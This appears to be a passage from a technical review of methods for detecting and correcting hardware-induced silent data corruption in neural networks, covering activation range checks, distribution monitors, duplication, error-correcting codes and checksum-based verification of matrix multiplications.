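Li and colleagues designed a range check that runs on the host processor instead of on the accelerator. After a layer finishes, its activations stay in the accelerator's global buffer while the next layer reads them. The host checks them during that time, so the check does not delay inference. Li and colleagues recommend placing checks after normalisation layers, where many harmless errors have already become too small to raise an alarm.

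They used the 10% margin and tested the check with 3,000 single-bit faults in each of five hardware components, for four number formats and three networks, which makes 180,000 injections. The average recall was 92.5% and the average precision 90.21%. (The paper's introduction gives 92.08% and 97.84%.)

Their version of precision compares alarms on harmless faults with all injected faults. The average precision of 90.21% means the check flagged about 17,600 harmless faults. If 2% of the injections had caused an SDC, it would have flagged about 3,300 harmful ones, and only 16% of its alarms would have been for harmful faults. This precision implies alarms on about 10% of harmless faults, but *Ranger* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) reports a false-positive rate of over 30% for the same detector, which may refer to particular networks or formats. Neither rate measures false alarms on fault-free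 runs.

The 92.5% recall excludes the cases where a range check is weakest. Besides the two narrow fixed-point formats, Li and colleagues omitted the small network ConvNet, where errors also lack strong symptoms and they expected low coverage. They had used the 16-bit omitted format to calculate Eyeriss's failure rates, and ConvNet's rate was by far the highest. They therefore reported no recall for ConvNet in that format, the combination that most needed protection.

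### Clipping inside the network

Ranger builds the range check into the network by adding operations that clip activations to their recorded bounds, without raising an alarm. The bounds come from a random 20% of the training images, with no added margin. For the image classifier VGG16, this meant about 186,000 images and an hour of computing. Each layer's recorded maximum settled quickly as the number of images grew.

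Clipping only the outputs of activation functions is not enough, because a fault can occur in the steps between them. Chen and colleagues give an example with two ReLU functions whose upper bounds are 10 and 1,000. A pooling step after the first ReLU should output 2, but a fault changes this to 1,026. The next convolution spreads the error to all its outputs, and the second ReLU clips each of them only to 1,000. Pooling selects or averages values, so its correct output cannot exceed the first ReLU's bound of 10. Ranger therefore applies that bound to the pooling step too, and the second ReLU's outputs become 10 instead of 1,000.

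The tests covered six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images. Each network received 5,000 single-bit faults (3,000 for the larger classifiers) on ten inputs in total. With 32-bit fixed-point numbers, clipping lowered the classifiers' average SDC rate from 14.92% to 0.44%. Clipping increased computation by about 0.5%.

Chen and colleagues did not inject faults into the last fully connected layer, so the 97% reduction applies only to faults in the rest of the network. The last layer's values directly determine the class scores, and they found that clipping there did not help. In VGG16 this layer accounts for only 0.0047% of the values a fault could hit, and they suggest computing it twice.

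Clipping helped one steering network, Dave, much less. For steering, a fault counted as an SDC if the angle was wrong by more than a threshold, which ranged from 15 to 120 degrees. Averaged over the thresholds, clipping lowered Dave's SDC rate from 20.42% to 7.35%. Dave calculates its angle with an arctangent, which turns a small error in its input into a large change of angle. A retrained version that outputs degrees directly started with a higher SDC rate, 49.49%, but clipping reduced it to about 4.5%.

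Tighter bounds remove more errors but also change correct values. When Chen and colleagues set the retrained network's bounds at the 99.9th percentile of the recorded activations instead of the maximum, the SDC rate fell further, to 2.9%. In fault-free runs, the average steering error rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, which they call a marginal loss. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, rose by 41%, so steering must have become much worse on some images.

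### High recall in floating point

Geissler and colleagues measured detection and correction separately in their 2021 study. They set the bounds using 143,000 training images and, as in Ranger, placed checks after activation, pooling and similar layers. They tested three FP32 classifiers, running ten repetitions of 10,000 injections on each. Each injection flipped a single bit, which could be any of the 32. An alarm in any layer counted as a detection.

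| Network | Recall, weight faults | Precision, weight faults | Recall, activation faults | Precision, activation faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 0.980 |
| VGG-16 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.820 |
| AlexNet | 0.989 | 1.0 | 0.994 | 0.913 |

Recall for weight faults is high because flips in the top exponent bit, which produced enormous values, caused at least 99.5% of the SDCs from weight faults in all three networks. With activation faults, flips in that bit caused 96% of the SDCs in ResNet-50 but only 40% in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet. The other harmful flips, in lower exponent bits and the sign bit, still pushed nearly all the affected runs out of bounds.

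Flips in those other bits also explain the precision of 0.82 in VGG-16, because they often pushed an activation just beyond its bound without changing the predicted class. These alarms are unnecessary, but they still indicate a real fault that an operator might want to know about.

The results apply to formats with eight exponent bits. Geissler and colleagues extend their conclusions to BF16 because it has as many exponent bits as FP32 and because flips in the mantissa caused no SDCs. This argument does not cover integer formats.

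#### Five ways to replace a bad value

The same study compared five corrections. Ranger, Clipper and Backflip replace each value on its own, while FmapRescale and FmapAvg also use other values from the layer's feature maps, the grids of activations that its filters produce.

| Method | What replaces a value above the upper bound T |
|---|---|
| Ranger | T |
| Clipper | 0 |
| Backflip | An estimate of the value before the flip: 0, 2 or T, depending on how far the value exceeds T |
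| FmapRescale | The value scaled down in proportion, so that the feature map fits within the bounds |
| FmapAvg | The average of the activations at the same position in the layer's undamaged feature maps |

Backflip chooses a replacement for a value that exceeds its bound by inferring the original from the effect of an exponent flip. If the value is more than 2⁶⁴ times the bound, only a 0-to-1 flip in the top exponent bit can have produced it, so the original was below 2, and Backflip sets the value to 0. It sets values between twice the bound and 2⁶⁴ times the bound to 2. It sets values only slightly above the bound to the bound, because the original was probably already large.

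These tests flipped only sign and exponent bits, so their SDC rates are about four times as high as when flips can occur in any of the 32 bits. With ten faults per image, weight faults changed the predicted class of at least 50% of images in the unprotected networks, and activation faults changed it for at least 32%.

Clipper and Backflip did best, reducing the SDC rate to about 1% or less for weight faults and below 0.5% for activation faults. FmapAvg matched them on weight faults but was weaker against large numbers of activation faults. Ranger protected much less well against weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A weight fault corrupts many activations in a feature map at once, and Ranger's clipping sets them all to the largest value the layer ever produced. Zeroing removes them, and the network can usually do without part of one feature map.

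#### Severity and risk

Geissler and colleagues also used their traffic-camera test to check whether correction removes harmless mistakes but leaves the critical ones. They ran a retrained ResNet-50 on 1,100 images.

With weight faults, the most common critical mistake was classifying a pedestrian as a car, which made up about a fifth of the critical SDCs. Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 99% of these mistakes. With activation faults, the most common critical mistake was classifying a pedestrian as background when one fault was injected, or a car as background when ten were. The two methods prevented more than 91% of these. The critical share of the remaining SDCs was similar to or lower than in the unprotected network, so correction did not make the average mistake more severe.

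The study combines detection, correction and severity in one formula. For each type of fault,

P_loss = P_failure × [(1 − P_detection) + (1 − P_mitigation)]

and the total risk is

Risk = Σ P_loss × Severity

P_failure is the probability that the fault occurs, which a monitor cannot change. If detection succeeds in 99% of cases and correction in 98%, the bracketed term is 0.01 + 0.02, so 3% of failures cause a loss. If 40% of those losses are critical (severity 1) and the rest have severity 0, the risk is 1.2% of P_failure.

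The sum in the bracket is a good approximation only when both probabilities are close to 1. For a system with no detection and no correction, the bracket would be 2, which would make losses twice as likely as faults. If correction depends on detection, the exact expression is 1 − P_detection × P_mitigation, which gives 2.98% in the example.

P_detection in the formula should be recall, the share of harmful faults that raise an alarm. Geissler and colleagues instead associate it with precision, the share of out-of-bounds runs that ended in an SDC or a DUE. For activation faults in VGG-16, precision is about 0.83 and recall is 1.0.

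### Monitors that watch distributions

A range check reacts to a single extreme value, so it may miss a disturbance that shifts thousands of activations slightly. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, built a monitor for both kinds of disturbance. They observed that a memory fault usually makes a few activations much larger, while noise or blur in the input image changes many activations by a small amount.

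The monitor adds up the activations in each feature map, which gives one number per filter. It then sorts these sums and takes eleven quantiles: the minimum, the 10th percentile, the 20th and so on up to the maximum. From fault-free images, it already has the lowest and highest value that each quantile normally takes. It converts each new quantile q into a score between 0 and 1:

score = ½ × [1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|)]

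Here q_max is the highest normal value, and a similar expression covers quantiles below the lowest normal value. If q_max is 200, quantiles of 200, 400 and 2,000,000 score 0.5, 0.88 and almost 1, respectively. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no comparisons, then uses the scores to classify the run as normal or as disturbed by a particular type of fault.

Geissler and colleagues tested the monitor on three object detectors and two classifiers in FP32, with bit flips in memory and with noise, blur and reduced contrast in the images. For object detectors, they counted any increase in missed or falsely reported objects as an SDC. When the tree could use every convolutional layer, precision was between 96.1% and 97.6% and recall between 98.0% and 99.4%. Two to four quantiles from two or three layers were enough to keep at least 95% of that performance. For such small monitors, the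 paper reports up to about 96% precision and 98% recall.

One of the monitored layers usually has to be near the end of the network, because a monitor cannot detect a fault that occurs in a later layer. Monitoring a second layer in the first half of the network helps distinguish image corruption from memory faults. The small monitors increased inference time by 0.3 to 1.6% for the object detectors, but by 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet, which require less computation.

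The 98% recall covers both hardware faults and corrupted images. In one object detector, recall for memory faults alone was 90.6%, the lowest for any type of fault. The campaign also included many extra flips in the top three exponent bits, which cause the largest errors. A campaign with flips in all bits might contain a larger share of harmful faults that are hard to detect.

The precision depends on the mix of runs in the test, which had about two faulty runs for each fault-free one. If all the faulty runs counted as SDCs, a precision of 96% with a recall of 98% would mean alarms on about 8% of the fault-free runs. At 30 images per second, that would be more than two false alarms every second. The most common false alarm was for noise in a normal image.

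#### Dr. DNA

Dr. DNA, a monitor developed with researchers at Meta, looks at individual activations as well as whole layers. The name refers to the distribution of neuron activations. Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems*, explain how it works. Before deployment, the software picks random activations in each layer and records a histogram for each one, a histogram for the layer, and the layer's smallest and largest values. During inference, it reads the same activations and calculates three scores:

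- how rare each activation's current value is in its own histogram;
- how far the layer's current distribution is from the recorded one, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the least total movement needed to turn one histogram into the other);
- whether the values are outside the recorded range.

The abnormality score is a weighted sum of the three. If it exceeds the normal scores by more than a set threshold, Dr. DNA stops the inference and reports an error. The individual histograms let it detect a value that is normal for the layer but unusual for a particular activation. For example, 50 may be normal in a layer that ranges from 0 to 100, but suspicious for an activation that has never exceeded 3.

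On ten vision models with four error models, Dr. DNA detected 95% of silent data corruptions on average and more than 90% in every case, with a false-positive rate of 0.03. In the same tests, a minimum/maximum range check detected 73%, with a false-positive rate of 0.07. A simplified version of Dr. DNA without the scores for individual activations detected only 16%, with a false-positive rate of 0.38, so those scores seem to matter a great deal.

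Range checks have scored 73%, 92.5% and about 99% in fault-injection campaigns that used different networks, number formats and injected errors. The highest figure comes from single-bit flips in FP32, where most harmful errors are very large, so it may not apply to systems with other kinds of faults.

### Errors inside the normal range

A range check cannot detect a bit flip that reduces an activation of 600 in AlexNet's first layer almost to zero, because the result is well within the bounds of −761 and 729. The same is true after a ReLU, where zero is both the lower bound and the most common value.

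The distribution monitors are also unlikely to detect the loss of one activation. The loss barely changes the sum of a feature map with thousands of values. Geissler and colleagues note that the lowest quantile is not a useful warning sign in networks with ReLU, because ReLU already removes negative values. Dr. DNA could detect the loss if it happened to monitor that activation and zero was rare there.

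In image networks, such errors seldom change the decision. An activation that drops to zero causes an error no larger than its own correct value, whereas an upward flip can cause an error of 10³⁸. In the 2021 tests by Geissler and colleagues, at most about 2 in 10,000 runs without an out-of-bounds value ended in an SDC. Those runs include all the ones in which the flip had no effect, so the figure shows that unnoticed SDCs were rare in that campaign but does not measure the monitor's recall for values that drop to zero.

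Plausible integer errors are a more serious gap, because they may account for a large share of the SDCs in a narrow format. With an input of 1, the INT8 weight that changes from 0.5 to 3.7 makes each affected activation 3.2 too high, which is usually within the bounds. In a layer that covers 50 by 50 positions, the sum of the feature map rises by about 8,000 if all the inputs are near 1. A quantile monitor might detect that, but a range check would not. If the same error affects only one activation, the sum rises by 3.2 and both methods miss it. The quantile monitor's tests used only FP32, so its advantage on INT8 errors is a prediction.

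Chen and colleagues tested Ranger with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, and it reduced the average SDC rate across all eight networks, including the two for steering, from 15.11% to 0.93%. However, they used 14 of the 16 bits for the integer part, so a bit flip could still add thousands to a value. The result is therefore little evidence of how well Ranger works with INT8 or the narrow formats that Li and colleagues left out.

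For such formats, Li and colleagues propose protecting the circuit instead of checking the activations. The remaining SDCs come mostly from flips in a few high-order bits, so a designer can use sturdier latches for those bits. In AlexNet on Eyeriss, a combination of three latch designs reduced the latches' failure rate by a factor of 100 and increased latch area by about 20% with FP16 and 25% with the narrow 16-bit fixed-point format. The method protects the latches in the arithmetic units but not the memory that feeds them.

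### Unusual but valid inputs

A range check can also raise an alarm when the hardware is working correctly, because bounds taken from a sample of images cannot include every activation that future images produce. In VGG16, 5 of 50,000 fault-free validation images produced activations that exceeded Ranger's bounds. Clipping those activations left the network's overall accuracy unchanged. When Chen and colleagues set them to zero instead, the network gave wrong answers for three of the five images.

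At a rate of one image in 10,000, a camera that supplies 30 images per second would produce an alarm about every five and a half minutes. Zeroing might cause a wrong answer about every nine minutes, if the network would otherwise have classified those three images correctly. At the failure rate estimated for AlexNet on Eyeriss, a critical SDC occurs about once in 34 trillion inferences. Zeroing would therefore cause about two billion wrong answers for each one caused by a hardware fault. The comparison mixes two networks and uses still photographs instead of video, but the gap is too large for these differences to matter much.

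Clipper did better than Ranger when every run contained a fault, but the ranking changes on a working chip, where nearly all runs contain none. To alter fewer correct values, a team could take bounds from more data, add a margin, or, as Backflip does, zero only values far beyond the bound.

In 2021, Geissler and colleagues checked that none of their test images exceeded the bounds when no fault was injected. They used 1,000 images for the three classifiers. A range check with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass such a test about 90% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent images without an alarm. Consecutive frames from one camera are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene.

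Bounds also depend on the task. The highest bound in any layer of ResNet-50 was about 45 for general photographs and about 19 after retraining for traffic cameras. A team that retrains the network or changes the camera has to record the bounds again and repeat the fault-free test.

The system can repeat an inference to find out what caused an alarm. If a transient fault corrupted an activation, the second run should raise no alarm. An unusual image will raise the same alarm again, but so will a corrupted weight or a permanent defect. To tell these apart, the system can reload the weights and run a stored image with a known result. Chen and colleagues warn that repeating the inference may take too long in a car.

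Commercial software lets users decide part of this trade-off. *Feature Value Detection*, part of the documentation for Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore, describes a setting for the absolute thresholds above which the software treats a value as abnormal. Lowering a threshold lets the software detect smaller fluctuations and raises the detection rate.

### Transformers and language models

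The studies of monitors so far all used vision models. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) tested a form of range protection on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Ordinary range checks use one pair of bounds for a whole layer, while RangeGuard divides the number line into intervals and assigns each stored value the code of its interval. The memory controller computes error-correcting bits from these codes and stores those bits with the data.

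When the processor reads the data, the controller recomputes the codes. If a flip has moved a value into another interval, the controller uses the error-correcting bits to recover the original interval and replaces the value with a typical one from that interval. A flip that leaves the value in the same interval goes undetected, but the error cannot exceed the interval's width. RangeGuard can therefore also detect a large value that drops to zero, if the two values belong to different intervals. It protects only data in memory, not the arithmetic.

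Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in BF16 weights and activations. Without protection, a single flip in a critical position could severely reduce the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on a multiple-choice science test. With RangeGuard, accuracy stayed steady at rates up to 10⁻⁶ flips per bit and fell only slightly at 10⁻⁵. The model's weights contain about 20 billion bits, so a rate of 10⁻⁶ means about 20,000 flips in the weights alone.

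The study also concludes that language models are much more fragile than image networks, because their accuracy dropped at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than for ResNet-50. Much of this gap may come from model size. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, or 400 million bits, so an error rate of 10⁻⁸ flips about four bits in its weights. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰ flips about two in Llama-3.2-1B. At these rates, some but not all runs of each model collapsed.

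One of the most detailed tests of an activation monitor for Transformers was done during training. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on six GPUs. Each Transformer block adds its results to a running vector for every token, and their monitor measures how the typical size of this vector changes with each addition. All six GPUs use the same weights at a given training step, so the monitor compares the change on each GPU with the median change on the other five. If one GPU deviates much more than usual, the monitor raises an alarm and the GPUs repeat the step.

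The monitor works poorly for queries and keys, the vectors that determine each token's attention weights on earlier tokens. Errors in them change those weights but barely change the size of the running vector. TrainSDC computes queries and keys twice and compares the results.

Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 elements of a layer's output. The table shows the share of these faults that raised an alarm. The figures for the monitor alone come from a smaller test with 48 faults per entry.

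| Corrupted elements | Llama, monitor and recomputation | Qwen, monitor and recomputation | Llama, monitor alone | Qwen, monitor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% | 35% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% | not tested | not tested |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 67% |

Across both models, the combined method detected 42% of the faults that corrupted 10 elements and 82% of those that corrupted 100,000. Xia and colleagues call this recall, but they divide by all injected faults, including harmless ones. Recall over harmful faults could therefore be higher, especially for faults that corrupt few elements. The result still matters for inference campaigns, which mostly corrupt one element at a time, because the method missed more than half of the faults even when they corrupted ten.

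Lowering the monitor's threshold caught more faults but also raised more false alarms. The lowest threshold flagged all 48 ten-element faults in Llama, but also 33 of 200 fault-free steps. The next threshold flagged 17 of the 48 faults and 3 of the 200 fault-free steps. The final threshold was higher still, and in longer runs it produced one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

Corrupting more elements did not make some faults easier to detect. Faults in the attention weights and in the scores used to calculate them made up 29% of all misses, and the number missed was the same at all three sizes. TrainSDC does not compute this part twice, so only the monitor could have detected these faults. The monitor also relies on comparison with other GPUs running the same weights at the same time. A single chip answering users' prompts has no such group, so an inference version would need a reference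 from recorded fault-free runs.

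## Duplication, memory codes and checksums

Xia and colleagues computed queries and keys twice because activation statistics revealed so little about errors in them. A system can also run a whole network twice on the same input and raise an alarm if the results differ. This is called duplication, or dual modular redundancy. It needs no recorded bounds and can detect errors of any size. If a bit flips during one of two runs on the truck picture, one run may rank "bird" first and the other "truck". The mismatch shows that a fault occurred, but not which run was wrong.

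With three runs, the system can choose a result by majority vote. This method, called triple modular redundancy, triples the computation but lets the system continue without another run.

### Faults that both copies share

Duplication only detects a fault that affects the copies differently. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs*, distinguish three forms by how much they duplicate:

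- the whole processor and its memory;
- the instructions, with both copies loading their data from the same memory address;
- only the arithmetic instructions.

Suppose a bit flip in memory has changed a weight from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸. If both copies of the computation load that weight, they produce the same wrong class, so comparing their outputs does not reveal the error. A third copy that loads the same weight would also produce that class. Duplication would expose the error only if each copy of the computation read its own set of weights from a separate memory.

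A permanent defect can have the same effect if the software assigns a multiplication to the same broken multiplier in both runs, because both then produce the same wrong result. Using two chips avoids this, since they are unlikely to have the same defect. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's self-driving computer, which has two fully redundant chips with redundant control logic and power.

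The measured recall of duplication therefore depends on where the team injects faults. Recall over critical SDCs will be close to 100% if the team corrupts activations in one of the two runs, but zero if it corrupts a weight that both runs read.

A scheme for language models that needs less computation has a similar weakness. Huang, Di and Li repeat only the first token of the answer, which the model generates twice from the same key-value cache after processing the prompt once. If the two tokens differ, the system discards the run and starts again. With computation faults in the prefill and first-token stages, this identified 82.2% of the trials in which the fault reduced accuracy, and it lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the cache during prefill, so the model used the same corrupted context both times.

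### What to compare

The system can compare predicted classes, final scores or the output of every layer. In the invented campaign with 10,000 injections, 180 faults changed the predicted class and 600 changed only the scores. Comparing classes would flag the 180 critical SDCs. Comparing scores bit by bit would flag all 780 SDCs, most of them tolerable. Comparing every layer's output would also flag many of the 9,000 masked faults. For example, it would detect an error of −1,000 before the ReLU removes it.

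As with range checks, these extra alarms reveal real faults, but in a car they may do more harm than good because the system repeats or abandons an inference that would have given the right answer.

Exact comparison also requires fault-free runs to agree to the last bit. Floating-point results depend on the order of additions, and a GPU may not always use the same order. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) repeated 44 test cases, including matrix multiplications, attention and a Transformer block, on one NVIDIA T4 GPU and got identical bits every time. Khosla warns against assuming the same for another GPU, driver or software version.

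### Selective duplication

*Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports that full duplication doubles the computation and cuts throughput by half or more. Duplication can add less time when a layer spends most of its time waiting for data. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) points out that memory bandwidth limits many layers on modern GPUs, which leaves arithmetic units free for redundant work.

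Engineers can also duplicate only the parts of a network where faults do the most damage. HarDNN, the method that Mahmoud and colleagues developed, ranks the feature maps of an image network by their vulnerability:

vulnerability = share of the network's multiply-accumulates × probability that an error in the map changes the class

Suppose map A takes 2% of the multiply-accumulates and an error in it changes the class 5% of the time, so its vulnerability is 0.001. Map B takes 1%, and an error in it changes the class 20% of the time, so its vulnerability is 0.002. Duplicating map B removes twice as much risk as duplicating map A and adds half as many multiply-accumulates.

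Faults rarely change the predicted class, so measuring this probability for every map takes many injections. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also used the average change in the network's loss, a continuous measure of how wrong its class probabilities are. Nearly every fault changes the loss at least a little. For ResNet-50, using the loss gave comparable rankings about ten times faster.

On average, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the output corruptions. In SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, 30% more computation cut the network's vulnerability to about a tenth of its original level. The estimates assume that memory has its own protection and that each fault corrupts one activation, so they do not cover a scheduler fault that corrupts 32 results at once.

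The most vulnerable parts can also change with the input. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, trained a small graph neural network to predict which inputs and components need protection. It was over 95% accurate in identifying critical ones, and adapting the protection reduced the computational overhead by 42.12% on average. However, accuracy does not measure recall, the share of critical cases that the predictor catches. If 5% of cases are critical, a predictor that labels every case safe is 95% accurate but misses all the critical ones.

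### Parity and error-correcting codes

For stored values, memory codes need much less extra storage than a second copy. The simplest is parity, which adds one bit to a group of bits so that the number of ones is even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd and the hardware detects an error, but it cannot identify which bit is wrong. If two bits flip, the number is even again and parity does not detect the error.

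An error-correcting code (ECC) uses several parity bits over overlapping groups, so that the pattern of failed checks identifies the wrong bit. In a small Hamming code, a word has seven positions. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits, and the others hold data:

| Parity bit at position | Group it checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

For the data 1011, the stored word is 0110011. If position 6 flips, the word becomes 0110001. The first group still has an even number of ones, but the other two do not. Their parity bits are at positions 2 and 4, which add up to 6, the position of the error, so the hardware flips that bit back.

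Server memory usually stores 8 check bits for every 64 data bits. The code corrects one wrong bit in a word. It detects two but cannot correct them, so the result is a DUE. Three wrong bits can look like a single wrong bit elsewhere in the word, and the hardware may then flip a correct bit. Designers often assign neighbouring memory cells to different words, so that a particle that upsets several adjacent cells leaves only one wrong bit in each word.

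Double bit flips are somewhat more harmful than single ones. When Huang, Di and Li flipped two bits in the same weight of Phi, average accuracy over 13 tasks was 61.92%, compared with 63.97% for one flip. Standard ECC would correct the single flip and report the double one.

ECC protects a value only while it is stored, so the arithmetic units and schedulers need other protection. Many latches and small buffers also need it, because designers typically limit codes to selected critical memory blocks to save computation and chip area, as Geissler and colleagues note.

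This can leave important parts unprotected. A code that corrected every single-bit flip in Eyeriss's weight buffers would remove most of AlexNet's estimated failures, but these buffers are small memories spread over more than a thousand processing elements. Hari and colleagues add that logic without any storage contributes significantly to the error rate for permanent and intermittent faults, and memory codes cannot protect that logic.

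### Checking a matrix multiplication

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks the arithmetic without repeating all of it. Huang and Abraham introduced it in 1984. It relies on a property of matrix multiplication, which this small example shows:

```
W = | 1  2 |     X = | 5  6 |     WX = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |          | 43  50 |
```

The columns of WX add up to [62, 72]. There is another way to get these sums. The columns of W add up to [4, 6], and multiplying this row by X gives

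[4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8] = [62, 72]

The results agree because it makes no difference whether the rows are added before or after the multiplication. If e is a column of ones and eᵀ is the same vector written as a row, then

eᵀ(WX) = (eᵀW)X

If a flipped bit changes the 50 in the output to 114, the second column adds up to 136 instead of 72, and the check fails. The row sums can also locate the error. The second row adds up to 157 instead of 93, so the wrong value is where that row and the second column meet. Subtracting the difference of 64 restores the 50.

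Errors can also cancel. If the 22 becomes 30 and the 50 becomes 42, the second column still adds up to 72. A check on column sums misses both errors, while a check on row sums catches them.

#### When the checksum is taken

A weight that changes before the software adds up the columns of W goes undetected. Suppose the 4 in W has become 5. The hardware now correctly multiplies the wrong matrix:

```
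W = | 1  2 |     WX = | 19  22 |
    | 3  5 |          | 50  58 |
```

The output columns add up to [69, 80]. The columns of the corrupted W add up to [4, 7], and [4, 7] times X is also [69, 80], so the check misses the fault. The software can catch it by storing the original sums, [4, 6], when it installs the network, because [4, 6] times X is [62, 72], which doesn't match the output. Weights stay the same from one inference to the next, so the software needs to compute their checksum only once.

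Activations change with every input, so their checksum cannot be stored in advance. If a value in X changes before the multiplication, both sides of the comparison use the wrong X and still match. Hari and colleagues saw this when they injected single-bit flips into the weights, inputs and outputs of one convolutional layer. A check with stored weight checksums caught every flip in the outputs and in nonzero weights, but none in the inputs. A version that also computed a checksum of the inputs before the convolution caught all three kinds.

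The inputs and weights were 8-bit integers, all set to 1. Integer sums are exact if the accumulator is wide enough, so the check could use strict equality. The result confirms the algebra but provides little information about floating-point networks.

#### Cost

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiply-accumulates. The column sums and the extra row take about 50 million operations, or 0.07% as many. Running time increases by a larger percentage because the software has to read the data again to add it up. Hari and colleagues estimate that the check on weights and inputs adds 6 to 23% to running time, although it adds less than 1% to the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues built the check into the multiplication program, so that it uses data the GPU has already loaded. Their version, which can also correct errors, was on average 8.89% slower than NVIDIA's library,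 even with hundreds of injected errors per minute.

The identity holds only for linear operations, so the software has to compare the sums before it applies ReLU or another activation function. Hari and colleagues suggest duplicating the operations that checksums cannot cover, which made up less than 1.4% of the computation in two of the image classifiers they studied.

### Why rounding requires a tolerance

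In floating point, the two sums can differ even without a hardware fault. BF16 keeps eight significant bits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 256, 1 and −256 in that order gives 0, but adding 256, −256 and 1 gives 1. A checksum adds the same numbers in a different order from the multiplication, so the check must allow differences up to some tolerance.

In the small example, a tolerance of 10 would still catch the change from 50 to 114 but would miss a change from 50 to 58. A tolerance of 5 would catch both, but it would also raise false alarms if rounding sometimes caused a difference of 6. The largest rounding differences on working hardware therefore limit how small an error the check can detect without raising false alarms.

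The usual formula for the tolerance is K × u, where K is the number of products in each output value and u is the relative rounding error of the format. The theory behind it requires K × u to be at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 in FP32 but about 32 in BF16, so the formula doesn't apply to BF16, which many language models use.

#### A measured tolerance for BF16

Khosla set the tolerance from measurements. The study, dated October 5, 2026, multiplied random 4,096 by 4,096 matrices with entries between −1 and 1 on a T4 GPU. For each row of the output, the software calculates

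r = |actual row sum − predicted row sum| / s

where s is what the row sum would be if every product in it were positive. If r exceeds the threshold in any row, the check raises an alarm.

Khosla collected about 80 million values of r from 20,000 fault-free multiplications, fitted a distribution to the largest ones, and extrapolated to find the threshold that would give one false alarm per million multiplications, which was 3.14 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, a language model with 32 blocks and seven weight matrices in each would raise a false alarm about once in 4,500 passes.

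The actual false alarm rate may be higher than one in a million. In an earlier set of 2,000 fault-free multiplications of the same size, the largest r was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold. At a rate of one in a million, only about one such set in 500 would contain a value above the threshold.

To measure detection, Khosla flipped bits in the finished output matrix. The table shows how many of 200 trials raised an alarm.

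| Bits flipped | One flip | Two flips | Four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four exponent bits | 166 | 193 | 200 |
| Lower four exponent bits | 138 | 179 | 196 |
| Sign bit | 156 | 189 | 200 |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check detected 304 of 400 single exponent flips, or 76%. Before collecting any data, Khosla had set 90% as the target.

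The size of the errors explains the pattern. With these matrices, s was about 4.2 million, so only errors above about 13 raised an alarm. A typical output value was about 21, and flipping its sign causes an error of 42, which is easy to detect. An exponent flip that reduces an output of 10 almost to zero causes an error of about 10, which the check misses. A flip in the lowest three mantissa bits changes a value by about 3% at most.

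Lowering the threshold to 2.68 × 10⁻⁶, the largest r in a set of 500 fault-free multiplications, increases the number of exponent flips detected only from 304 to 320 of 400, a gain of four percentage points. But the r of a new fault-free multiplication has about a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding the largest of 500 earlier ones, so this threshold would produce a false alarm roughly every 500 multiplications.

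The study also found two errors that other teams could make. First, an earlier version of the check compared only the sum of the whole output matrix. It caught only 45% of single exponent flips and no sign flips, because the combined rounding error of all 4,096 rows could hide a single wrong value. Second, some exponent flips made r infinite or undefined. The analysis program's comparison with the threshold then returned false, so the program recorded the most obvious failures as misses. This lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some groups.

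Khosla did not corrupt the input matrices or partial sums, and did not run a neural network. The study therefore can't show how many of the missed flips would have changed a model's answer. Most flips in the lowest mantissa bits probably would not have changed it.

### Norm bounds

A check that needs less computation tests only whether each output is small enough to be possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the magnitude of the product of a row and a column is at most the row's length times the column's length. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the small example, the longest row of W is [3, 4], with length 5, and the longest column of X is [6, 8], with length 10, so no correct output can exceed 5 × 10 = 50 in magnitude.

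This bound catches the change from 50 to 114 but misses a change from 19 to 49. It equals the largest output here because [3, 4] and [6, 8] point in the same direction. In a large layer the bound is usually much looser. Two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries, where each entry is about 1 in magnitude, have a typical dot product of about 64 and a bound of 4,096. The method resembles a range check, except that the bound comes from the current weights and inputs instead of recorded runs.

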